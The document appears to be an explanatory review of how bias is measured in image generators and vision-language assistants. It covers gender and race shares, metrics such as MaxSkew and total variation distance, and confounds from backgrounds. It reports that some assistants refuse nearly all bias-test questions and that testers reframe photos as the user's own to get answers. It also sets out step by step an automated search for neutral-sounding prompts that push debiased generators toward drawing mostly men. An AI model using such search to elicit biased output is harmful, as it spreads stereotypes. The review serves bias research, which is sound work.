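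The paper also compares the four versions with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, using 20 images for each of five occupations and a single template. It reports 84.5% men for the Stable Diffusion versions and 68.5% for GPT-image-1, then calls the difference small because Cramér's V is only 0.080. For two groups and two outcomes, V is

V = |p₁ − p₂| × √(w₁w₂) / √(p(1 − p))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two groups, p is the share in all the images together, and w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the images. GPT-image-1 supplied 100 of the 2,100 images, so √(w₁w₂) ≈ 0.21. With equal groups it would be 0.5. The 16-point gap gives V ≈ 0.09 with the actual group sizes and 0.19 with equal ones. If GPT-image-1 had drawn no men at all, V would still be only 0.45. The small V therefore mostly reflects the small number of GPT-image-1 images.

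A 16-point gap matters to users, but this comparison is too weak to establish one. The margin of error for each occupation is about ±20 points. A share of 68.5% is also impossible with 100 images, and the paper's own figures for the five occupations average 70%. The researchers chose these occupations after testing the other models, because those models' output was most stereotyped on them, so almost any model tested later would look good by comparison.

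### Workforce data from another country

Most of these comparisons use US statistics. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five generators with English and German prompts for 151 occupations and compared the results with German employment data. It found that the generators did not generally exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance. In technical occupations, every generator except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller majority of men than the German workforce has.

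The German prompts complicate this result because German job titles have a gender. The ordinary word for an accountant, "Buchhalter", is masculine, so it is hard to write a short neutral prompt. Klassert and colleagues therefore included other forms, and a quarter of their German prompts used the feminine title, which specifies a woman. If these prompts count towards the German totals, as seems likely, they hide much of the imbalance. In construction and maintenance, women are 14% of the faces for English prompts and 30% for German ones. If a quarter of the German faces came from prompts for women, only about 6% of the rest would be women.

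The prompt language had a clearer effect on the ethnicity of the faces. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of white faces rose from 68% for English prompts to 97% for German ones. With DALL·E 3 it rose only from 43% to 46%, perhaps because OpenAI's software rewrites each prompt in English before the generator receives it.

### What tests of newer generators find

In tests, newer commercial generators differed more in the gender of the people they drew than in their race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used four prompts that didn't mention an occupation, such as "someone, photorealistic", on the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. More than 96% of the 3,200 images showed people whom the software classified as White. Gemini mostly drew women, while GPT mostly drew men. *BiasIG* (2026) also finds more bias by race than by sex in recent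 open generators. It rates SDXL as fairly balanced by sex, but in *Newer Is Not Fairer* SDXL drew the largest share of men of any version tested, so the choice of prompts and scoring matters here too.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a better reference for race. Its prompts contain places, occupations or surnames, for which public statistics give the actual racial mix. The expected mix differs between towns, so a generator can't do well by always drawing the same one. Of the three generators tested, Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people the most and drew lighter and more uniform skin tones than the others. It also had the largest disparity for Black people with place and surname prompts.

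The wording and format of a request also change the result. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a man for 82.1% of 67 occupations when the prompt named the job, but for 65.7% when it described the work. Each figure is based on one image per occupation. Klassert and colleagues also found less imbalance when the prompt described the job or asked for a group. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and other generators. Their storyboards and comics contained more biased content than their single photographs, and more so for Korean prompts than for English ones. A generator has to invent more people, roles and settings for a story than for a single photograph, so stereotypes have more chances to appear.

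*EmergencyBias* tested seven generators on roles outside work, using emergency scenes, and found that both the person in trouble and the nearest bystander were usually men. On its combined scale for demographic bias, where higher is worse, Nano Banana 2 scored 17.6, GPT-Image-1.5 24.6 and Qwen-Image-2512 37.1. Gender varied more between generators than skin tone did, which is consistent with Gemini and GPT defaulting to opposite genders.

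Headcounts also don't measure how a generator depicts the people it includes. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) fixes the group, sex and occupation in most of its prompts, so that the pictures can differ in how people look. It covers 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8.

### Searching for prompts automatically

Developers can train a generator to give balanced results on the usual occupation prompts. Plitsis and colleagues therefore search for other neutral-sounding prompts that still produce mostly one group. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, works as follows when the target is men:

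1. The researchers instruct a language model, Mistral 7B, to write a prompt for a picture of a person without mentioning gender. It continues from an opening such as "A photo of a person working as a".
2. The language model proposes possible next words or parts of words. This gives about 100 candidate beginnings at each step.
3. The image generator processes each candidate together with ten partly formed pictures. A simple classifier reads the activations in the middle of the generator's network and estimates how likely each finished picture is to show a man.
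4. The program scores every candidate, keeps the ten best and extends them in the same way, a procedure known as beam search. It stops after at most 20 steps and returns the prompt with the best score.

The score of a prompt s is

J(s) = log P(s) + λ log(average probability of a man)

P(s) is the probability the language model gives to the text, and it is higher for natural sentences that follow the instruction. The weight λ sets how much the bias counts. Suppose one candidate has a log-probability of −20 and an average probability of 0.5 for a man, and another has −25 and 0.9. With λ = 1, the scores are −20.7 and −25.1, so the more natural prompt scores higher. Raising λ to 10 changes the scores to −26.9 and −26.1, which puts the more biased prompt ahead.

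The researchers then generated ten finished images for each prompt and labelled them with a separate classifier. They tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same model with two methods of reducing bias. One method fine-tunes the model, and the other, DiffLens, adjusts it while it generates an image.

| Men in the images | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
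| Language model, neutral instruction | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The curated list mixes occupations that lean towards men with others that lean towards women, so the 53% in the first cell does not mean that the original model is fair. The 49% for the fine-tuned model reflects more balanced results for individual prompts, but only for prompts like those on the list. With different prompts, most of the pictures show men again.

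The search accounted for only part of the increase. Telling the language model to favour men, without a search, raised the share of men to 85% on the original model and 73% on the fine-tuned one, and the search added six and three points respectively. The search made a large difference only with DiffLens. On two newer generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the instruction alone beat the search, although the researchers could use only one partly formed picture per candidate there instead of ten. Searches for women were also less successful. On the fine-tuned model they reached 42% women, below the 51% from the curated list.

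Many of the prompts revealed the gender. Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to find and discard these, which removed 17% of the search's male-directed prompts for the original model and 22% for the fine-tuned one, compared with only about 2% of the prompts from the simple instruction. The filter's standard for a neutral prompt is also debatable. One published example describes an engineer serving cake in a red dress, and another describes a doctor devoted to "her patient's well-being", so a generator that draws women for these prompts is mostly following the prompt.

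The subtler examples are more informative because a list of occupations would miss them. For instance, men made up 58% of the images for "artist" and 79% after the researchers added "focusing intently". Further fine-tuning on the discovered prompts can also help reduce the bias. In a small experiment, it lowered men's share under a new search from 71% to 47%. The 91% is a rate for adversarial prompts, not everyday ones.

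### Open-ended discovery

Prompt search still requires the tester to choose a category (gender, race or age) in advance. Two earlier methods, OpenBias and TIBET, use a language model to propose the categories. For the prompt "a person cooking", the language model might suggest gender, age and the type of kitchen, each with a question such as "How old is the person?" The image generator then produces the images, a vision model answers the questions about each image, and the tester counts the answers. TIBET starts from a single prompt, while OpenBias starts from a collection of prompts.

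Abdel Magid and colleagues object that these methods are less open than they seem, because the vision model can find only what the questions ask about. The language model writes the questions without seeing the pictures, so they reflect the biases it predicts. The researchers' own object counts revealed details that such questions would probably miss. Nearly every picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. For "a limb difference", the people usually wore shorts, and some carried branch-like sticks that may have been badly drawn crutches.

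A detector also misses some things, such as a condescending pose, and an unexpected pattern is not necessarily harmful. A person still has to decide that the wheelchairs are a problem, because most disabled people don't use one, and that the shorts may simply make the limb visible.

### What human voters notice

Klassert and colleagues also invited people to compare the generators on a website. Each visitor saw a prompt with up to four images from each of two anonymous generators, and voted on which was better for bias, image quality and match to the prompt. They collected 459 such comparisons and turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A generator rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

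1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

DALL·E 3 ranked best on bias with a rating of 1114, followed by Midjourney v6.1 with 1024, so DALL·E 3 should win about 63% of comparisons between the two. DALL·E 3 also had the most even mix of gender and ethnicity according to the automatic labels. With English prompts alone, however, Midjourney was slightly ahead (1061 to 1050), although 70% of its faces were White, compared with 43% for DALL·E 3. The English ratings are based on 251 comparisons across ten pairs of generators, so an 11-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

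A deeper problem with the votes is that four pictures are too few to show a pattern. A generator that draws men and women equally often will produce four people of the same gender in one set out of eight. One that draws 70% men will do so in about one set out of four, so a voter can't reliably tell the two generators apart. Klassert and colleagues also defined bias by how the people shown fit "existing societal expectations", so a voter could reasonably reward four female nurses for matching expectations or penalise them for being a stereotype.

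Votes on quality gave the opposite result. DALL·E 3 came last with a score of 868, far behind FLUX.1-dev's 1176, which corresponds to losing about 85% of contests between them. Tuning a generator on general preference votes would therefore have pushed it towards FLUX.1-dev, whose faces were 87% White for English prompts. Human ratings are more useful for judging what a person can see in one picture, such as whether it is demeaning, than for measuring the shares of different groups.

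### Testing for over-correction

A generator can also add diversity where it doesn't belong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and the US founding fathers as people of several races. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was wrong. None of the occupation tests above would have detected this, and a test that compares output with equal shares might have given it a good score.

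OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test for this failure as well as the usual tests. It uses prompts such as "The founding fathers", which don't mention race or gender but make both clear, and counts how often the people drawn have the expected attributes. For open prompts, such as "a doctor", OpenAI repeated each one 20 times and checked whether the results ever varied.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
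|---|---|---|
| Men, open prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| White people, open prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Expected people for historically fixed prompts | 92% | 97% |

Image generators should be tested on both open prompts, such as "a doctor", and historical ones, such as the founding fathers. A generator could do very well on the first kind by picking a race and gender at random, or on the founding fathers by drawing only White men. GPT-4o improved on both kinds, so more variety for open prompts need not mean less accuracy for historical ones. But generated images of the founding fathers became notorious in 2024, and any developer would make sure to fix that case. A harder test would use less famous cases and groups that were mixed in known proportions.

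GPT-4o drew men 79% of the time overall (second row), but the share varied widely between prompts. For 54% of the prompts, it drew the same gender in all 20 attempts. If it had drawn men 79% of the time for every prompt, nearly all the prompts would have produced at least one woman. The addendum's figures for DALL·E 3 conflict with those of Klassert and colleagues, who found roughly equal numbers of men and women. Different prompts probably explain part of the conflict. Differences in how each team accessed the generator may also contribute, because the software that rewrites prompts can change who appears.

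OpenAI has stopped publishing results from these tests. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* cover prompts designed to produce forbidden images, such as sexual or extremist ones. Neither reports the gender or race of the people drawn for an ordinary prompt, or any score for historical accuracy, so the official comparison that began with DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o does not include these models.

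## How are models that interpret images tested for biased answers?

Testers show a model photographs of people from different groups, ask the same question about each one, and compare the answers. This worked on the open assistants of 2024, but GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, decline most questions about a stranger's job or character. A newer test therefore presents the photograph as the user's own and asks for something unrelated, such as a short story. Every model tested this way answers. However, even an unbiased model would get a bias score above zero, and the researchers do not report how far above.

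### Labelling faces with harmful words

An image-text matching model can sort photographs into any categories a user types in, even if it wasn't trained on them, which researchers call zero-shot labelling. To test a model for bias, they mix harmful labels with ordinary ones and count how often each demographic group receives the harmful ones. For *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace portraits and 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime labels, and four non-human labels such as "animal" and "gorilla".

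| Group | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

In OpenAI's test, Black people received the non-human labels far more often than anyone else, but White and Indian people received crime labels most often. In Birhane and colleagues' later test, Black men had the highest "criminal" rate of any men. The competing labels may explain the difference. In OpenAI's test, a crime label had to score higher than a label for the person's race and gender. Caption writers seldom mention that someone is white, so CLIP may have learned to recognise a "White man" less well than an "East Asian man". The high rate of crime labels for White people could then partly reflect a low score for the correct label.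 Birhane and colleagues used the same competing label, "human being", for everyone, which makes their comparison between groups easier to interpret.

Adding the label "child" roughly halved the rate of harmful labels for people aged 10 to 19. The minimum probability for showing a label also affects the results. When OpenAI's researchers let CLIP attach several labels to photographs of members of the US Congress, a 4% minimum produced mostly "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A product that shows only the top label would hide these associations, but an image search for "mobster" could still reveal them.

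### Measuring bias in image search

For search, testers use a measure called MaxSkew, which comes from *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper on LinkedIn's search for job candidates. The tester enters a neutral description, such as "a photo of a doctor", and takes the k images that the model ranks highest. Each group then has a skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k / group's reference share)

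MaxSkew@k is the largest of these skew values. If 70 of the top 100 "doctor" images show men and the reference is one half, the skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women, so MaxSkew@100 is 0.34. The maximum possible score is ln 2 = 0.69 for two equal groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven, so scores for gender and race are on different scales.

Ramos and colleagues use each group's share of the whole image pool as the reference. If 60% of the pool were men, the same 70 men would give ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15. This measures only the skew that the model adds, although a person searching for doctors would still see 70 men.

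An unbiased model scores above zero on average, because MaxSkew can't be negative and a random selection rarely matches the pool's proportions exactly. If a model picked 100 images at random from a large, balanced pool, the more common gender would have about 54 of them on average, for a MaxSkew of about 0.08. With seven equal groups, the largest would have about 19 images instead of 14, and MaxSkew would be about 0.3. Taking the top 1,000 images, as Ramos and colleagues did with FairFace, reduces the score expected by chance for gender to about 0.025. Averaging over many descriptions also hides the direction of the bias. A model that returns men for "doctor" and women for "nurse" can have the same average as one that returns men for both.

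### Yes, no or unsure

A tester can question an assistant directly. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open assistants with questions about 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations. A photograph can't show whether someone is stubborn or works well under pressure, so if the answers differ between men and women, the difference must come from the model's associations with gender or from something else in the picture. To limit the influence of other things in the picture, the researchers used another assistant to find photographs that gave clues to a person's job, and discarded them. They used 5,000 photographs, balanced by gender, and varied the wording of the questions. The assistants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

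The basic measure is the gap in "yes" rates:

gap = (share of "yes" for images of men) − (share of "yes" for images of women)

If an assistant calls 30% of the men and 22% of the women selfish, the gap is +8 percentage points. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) counted answers this way in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* and found that objects and backgrounds can shift the gap considerably. The 2024 study instead compared the average probability the model gave to "yes". This detects smaller differences, since a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 may not change the answer. But companies often keep these probabilities private, so testers of commercial models usually have to count answers.

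All 22 assistants had a statistically significant gap for more than 65% of the traits. They tended to link "moody", "arrogant" and "stubborn" with men. They tended to link more of the skills with women, including planning and multitasking, but linked "lead" and "work under pressure" more with men. The gaps for occupations followed the gender balance of the US workforce, with construction workers and carpenters at the male end and nurses and hairdressers at the female end. Three models in the InternVL2 series had significant gaps for more than 80% of occupations, compared with less than 40% for most of the older LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models.

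These percentages measure how many gaps exist, not how large they are. Suppose the probability of "yes" varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 500 images of each gender, a gap of about 4 points would pass the study's threshold (p < 0.001). With 5,000 of each, 1.3 points would be enough, so the same model would look more biased in a larger test.

A gap of zero doesn't mean that the answers are good, because an assistant that called everyone arrogant would also have no gap. The researchers tried to reduce bias by training five of the assistants to give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. Retraining all of the language model's main layers cut the average share of occupations with a significant gap from 56% to 29%, but it also lowered the score on MMBench, a general test, by 24%. "Unsure" would be a more sensible target for questions that nobody can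 answer from a photograph, but the researchers didn't use it because the models seldom gave it much probability before this training.

### Guessing the gender of a hidden worker

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, from May 2026, uses pictures in which the person's gender isn't apparent, whereas the tests above all use pictures in which it is easy to see. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. An annotator removed any with visible signs of gender, which left 60 images per occupation. The researchers then asked four open assistants to describe what each person was doing.

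Two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and it described 80% of the delivery drivers as men. The researchers then made the models answer with one word, "male" or "female".

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Female" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 12–42% |
| Waiter | 69.8% | 0–2% |
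| Nurse | 87.3% | 42–67% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 3–28% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 60–88% |

Neutral descriptions therefore don't show that a model is unbiased. In every one of the 15 occupations except pilot, the models guessed "female" less often than the workforce figures would suggest. One model answered "male" for a florist even though its explanation, when requested, described flower shops as "typically associated with women".

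Forcing a guess exaggerates how strongly the assistant leans toward one gender. An assistant that assigned each hairdresser a 55% probability of being a man could answer "male" every time and get the same score as one that assigned 100%. The pictures may also contain cues, such as broad shoulders, that a single annotator missed. A good comparison would be the guesses of a group of people shown the same images. Real photographs gave closely matching answers (a correlation of 0.90), but the researchers tried them only for construction workers and nurses.

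The researchers also looked inside the models. For each small patch of a picture, they found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms and calculated which gender predominated. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the patches leaned female halfway through the network, but the lean faded or reversed before the model produced its answer. The same fading appeared, more weakly, in a version of Qwen2-VL that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so this training probably strengthened the pattern rather than creating it. Clothing colour also had an effect, with a pink hat cutting the male lean for construction workers by about half.

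### Whose photographs?

The choice of people in a test collection and the way they were labelled affect what a test can find. FairFace is the usual choice for faces. Another collection is Meta's *FACET*, for which Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) had trained annotators label people in 52 categories, such as "nurse" and "guitarist". The researchers left out race because they don't consider it visible. The newest of the three is Sony's FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*.

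| | FairFace | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 108,501 faces | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | 10,318 images, 1,981 people |
| Source of the labels | annotators | trained annotators | mostly the people shown |
| Gender | two categories | perceived presentation, three categories | pronouns, six categories |
| Race or similar | seven races | ten skin tones | 20 ancestry regions, six skin tones |

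Everyone pictured in FHIBE agreed to the use of their images for testing AI and can withdraw at any time. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 2.8% of those in FACET. The dataset cost about $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project. Xiang and colleagues paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which they published 10,318, and spent about $450,000 more on checks, legal work and a data platform.

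The researchers used the collection to test CLIP and BLIP-2, a 2023 model that answers questions about images. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It often got the gender wrong for men with long hair. When asked why a person was likeable, BLIP-2 gave answers such as "because she is a woman". When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and men. That question presumes guilt, so the results are weak evidence of how the model behaves in everyday use. Both models are also much older than the assistants people use now.

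Self-reported labels are less useful for studying stereotypes, because a person's stated ancestry may not be visible in an image. Small groups are a bigger limitation. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes nearly 400 images per group.

Different image collections can also give opposite results. Software that detects people worked better for darker skin on FHIBE but better for lighter skin on FACET. For one detector, Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference on FHIBE to how much of the body was visible. Skin tone made no significant difference among pictures that showed most of the body.

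### When the assistant declines

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, August 2026) reported how often recent assistants refuse the questions in existing tests. The team, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, sampled 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and checked the answers by hand. The benchmarks included SBBench, which pairs images of several people with questions such as who is more intelligent; VLA-gender, the yes/no test from 2024; and Pairs, Fraser and Kiritchenko's set of matching pictures.

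| Share of prompts refused | VLA-gender | Pairs | SBBench | ModScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 81% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 52% | 83% | 49% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 71% | 61% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 41% | 80% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90% | 35% | 90% | 94% |

GPT-5 refused 97% of the 300 VLA-gender prompts, leaving nine answers, far too few to compare men with women. But Hirota and colleagues count "unsure" as a refusal, and the test includes that option so that a model can avoid a biased answer. A model that answers "unsure" about everyone has therefore, in a sense, passed the test. It is still unknown whether such a model treats people differently when the question isn't obviously about them.

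A model can refuse to answer more often for one group than for another. Suppose an assistant answers a question for 50 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and half of its answers for each group are "yes". The gap in "yes" rates among the answers is zero, though men are five times as likely to get an answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) treats this kind of omission as a limit of tests that score only the content of answers.

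A model's refusal may also depend on the exact word, so testing only words used in training can miss failures. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studies models that pick out the part of an image that a text describes. The researchers trained one to abstain when the text names something a photograph can't show, such as religion or nationality, and tested it on 4,317 photographs from PHASE. It abstained in 99.7% of cases for words used in training, 62% for other words from the same benchmark, and 12.5% for words from outside the benchmark, including "the immigrant" and "the foreigner".

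### The photograph as the user's own

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by changing what the photograph is for. The prompt begins "I've attached my photo" and then asks for one of three things:

- **A story.** The assistant writes about an imaginary person and states the character's job, education, family situation and personality, among other things. Each group supplies 500 photographs from FairFace.
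- **An explanation.** The assistant explains a term such as "entropy" or "fugue". A language model then picks the most technical of the explanations written for different groups. It agreed with human judges in 97 of 100 cases.
- **An exam answer.** The assistant answers multiple-choice questions in six college subjects, and the researchers compare its accuracy between groups.

No model refused any of the 300 prompts sampled from these tasks.

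The score for all three is based on total variation distance, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. In the story task, take all the stories about, say, engineers. Let P be the share of them written for users in a given group, and let G be the number of groups. If the photograph made no difference, every P would be close to 1/G. The distance is half the sum of the deviations:

TVD = ½ Σ |P − 1/G|

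The score is TVD divided by its largest possible value, 1 − 1/G, and multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0 to 100. If 60% of the engineer stories went to men and 40% to women, TVD is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and the score is 100 × 0.1/0.5 = 20. The researchers average the scores for all the jobs, personality traits and so on. Here are seven of the 20 models.

| | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exam answers, gender |
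|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

A gender score of 14.5 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43, and a score of 48 to a split of 74 to 26. The differences often followed stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o wrote about a mechanic for an image of a man and a nurse for an image of a woman. Commercial models had a lower average story score than open ones (19.0 compared with 29.3). Hirota and colleagues conclude that commercial models are consistently less biased, but three open models had lower gender scores for stories than GPT-4o. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by their appearance only lowered its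 gender score for stories from 27.3 to 25.2.

### What would an unbiased model score?

An unbiased model would not score zero, for the same reason as with MaxSkew. A job that appears in only one story scores 100, because that story went to one gender. For a job that appears in n stories, an unbiased model's expected gender score is roughly 80/√n once n is more than a handful. That is 8 for a job with 100 stories and 15 for one with 30. The published formula gives rare jobs the same weight as common ones, so an unbiased model would match GPT-5's 14.5 if a typical item appeared in about 30 of the 1,000 stories. For race, with seven groups and 3,500 stories, it would match GPT-5's 16.8 if a typical item appeared in about 45.

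Hirota and colleagues do not report the score expected by chance. They could estimate it from the stories they already have by shuffling the users' gender labels at random, recomputing the score, repeating this a thousand times, and averaging the results. Only the excess over that average would be evidence of bias.

Even without that baseline, the detailed results are informative for attributes with few possible values. The extraction prompt lists three family situations (single, married and single parent), so each should appear in hundreds of stories. If the three were equally common, chance would give a score of about 4 for gender and 3 for race. InternVL3.5-14B scored 37.5 for gender on family situation, which is too high to be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 11.5 for gender, which is probably also a real effect, but only 4.7 for race. Rare jobs may account for much of its far higher racial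 score for jobs (25.1). The evidence is therefore strong for gender bias in the high-scoring models but weak for racial bias in GPT-5's stories.

Chance may also account for some of the smaller scores on the other tasks. If the researchers pooled the 2,000 comparisons for each subject, an unbiased model would score about 1.8 for gender on explanations. The lowest-scoring models scored 2.3, not far above that, while InternVL3-14B scored 14.4, well above the level expected by chance. In the exam task, more capable models had lower bias scores (a correlation of −0.81 for gender), but they would have lower scores even if no model were biased. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% cuts the score expected by chance to about a third, because fewer wrong answers can fall unevenly between groups.

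### Is an adapted story a harm?

Hirota and colleagues argue that a face doesn't show what someone knows or likes, so an assistant that adapts its answer to the face must be guessing from gender or race. They regard that guess as a stereotype. But they allow the assistant to give a story's main character the user's apparent gender or race, and they leave those attributes out of the score.

The argument is stronger for explanations than for stories. If a woman gets a simpler account of entropy than a man would, she has received worse help and has no way of knowing it. A story about a nurse does her very little harm, although millions of such stories would repeat the stereotype. Even the explanation prompt isn't quite neutral, because the request to teach the term "so that I can understand it" gives the assistant a reason to guess the user's level.

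Allowing the character to match the user also makes the story score harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant gives women female characters and tends to make female characters nurses, whoever is asking. The jobs would then differ between male and female users, even though the photograph affected only the character's gender. Linking women with nursing is still a stereotype, but a tester could find it without a photograph by asking for a story about a woman. Comparing only the stories with female characters, between male and female users, would show whether the photograph also affects the job directly.

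An assistant can also learn who is asking from cues other than a photograph. When Hirota and colleagues gave the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman", its gender score for stories was 21.4, compared with 27.3 for the related Qwen2.5-VL-7B with photographs. The gap may not be due to the cue, since the models also differ. *Melange* (2026), a benchmark from October, is better suited to this comparison because it presents the same 12,640 scenarios both as text and as images, with 126,400 generated pictures in all. Two studies of text models from January 2026 suggest that the choice of cue matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares cues for the same group in requests for medical, legal and salary advice. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) finds that stating one's group outright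 has a strong influence, and that models don't treat a name or an earlier conversation the same way. A bias found with users' photographs may therefore be absent, or different, when the assistant knows only a name.

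## Do the tests measure a response to the person or to the rest of the picture?

Tests that use ordinary photographs usually measure a response to both the person and the rest of the picture. Men and women tend to appear with different objects and in different places, and those objects and places can change a model's answer regardless of who is in the picture. When researchers edited only the face in a photograph, some models still treated groups differently, but many of the differences were too small or inconsistent to be convincing.

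### How a kitchen can look like gender bias

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. Eighty of the women are in kitchens and 20 are in offices, and the numbers are reversed for the men. The tester asks whether each person would make a good cook. The table shows how often two invented models answer "yes".

| | Women in kitchens | Men in kitchens | Women in offices | Men in offices | All women | All men |
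|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Model A ignores gender completely, yet the test finds a gap of 30 percentage points. Model B favours men by 30 points in either room, yet the test finds no gap at all. The overall rate for each gender g is an average over the backgrounds b:

P(yes | g) = Σ P(yes | g, b) × P(b | g)

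The model determines only the first factor, P(yes | g, b). The second, P(b | g), is how often each background appears in the test's photographs of each gender. The kitchen is a spurious feature, meaning something other than the person that varies with the person's group and affects the output.

Real photographs have many such features. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) found that a classifier could still predict gender after the researchers hid the person, because the backgrounds differed. The cues it learned from one dataset also worked on another.

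In 2025, Hirota and colleagues looked for these cues in four collections that researchers use to test for gender bias. They trained classifiers to predict a person's gender, each from only one kind of information: a list of detected objects, the picture with the person blacked out, the colours in an 8-by-8-pixel version, or its brightness. The samples had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right half the time.

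| Correct predictions from | COCO | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.3% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| Background | 60.9% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| Colour | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Brightness | 51.0% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 60.1% |

Objects are the strongest cue to gender, but some of them may be part of the person's appearance rather than the surroundings. The detector recognises about twenty thousand kinds of object, probably including ties and dresses, which are part of how people present their gender.

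### Blurring backgrounds and covering objects

To find out whether these features affect bias scores, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs and repeated the tests. They measured bias by the gap in "yes" rates for six assistants and by MaxSkew for five CLIP-type models. The weakest alterations blacked out 10% of the detected objects, blurred everything except the person, or shifted the hue or brightness by up to 10 steps on a 255-step scale. Even with the strongest alterations, people's judgments of the person's gender matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time.

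The researchers measured each effect as a relative change:

Δ = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|

Covering 10% of the objects changed the score of the assistant LLaVA-OneVision by 20.1% on average. Weakly blurring the background changed it by 165.84% on COCO. Changing the hue usually had a smaller effect, and changing the brightness had the smallest. When the CLIP-type model SigLIP ranked pictures for "a photo of an unkind person", its top ten before and after weak blurring had only one picture in common.

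The percentages are large partly because the original scores are small. The table shows the effect of weak background blur on three assistants. A positive gap means more "yes" answers for men.

| | Original gap, in points | Gap after blurring | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision on COCO | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| EAGLE on COCO | +0.57 | +0.35 | 0.22 | 39% |
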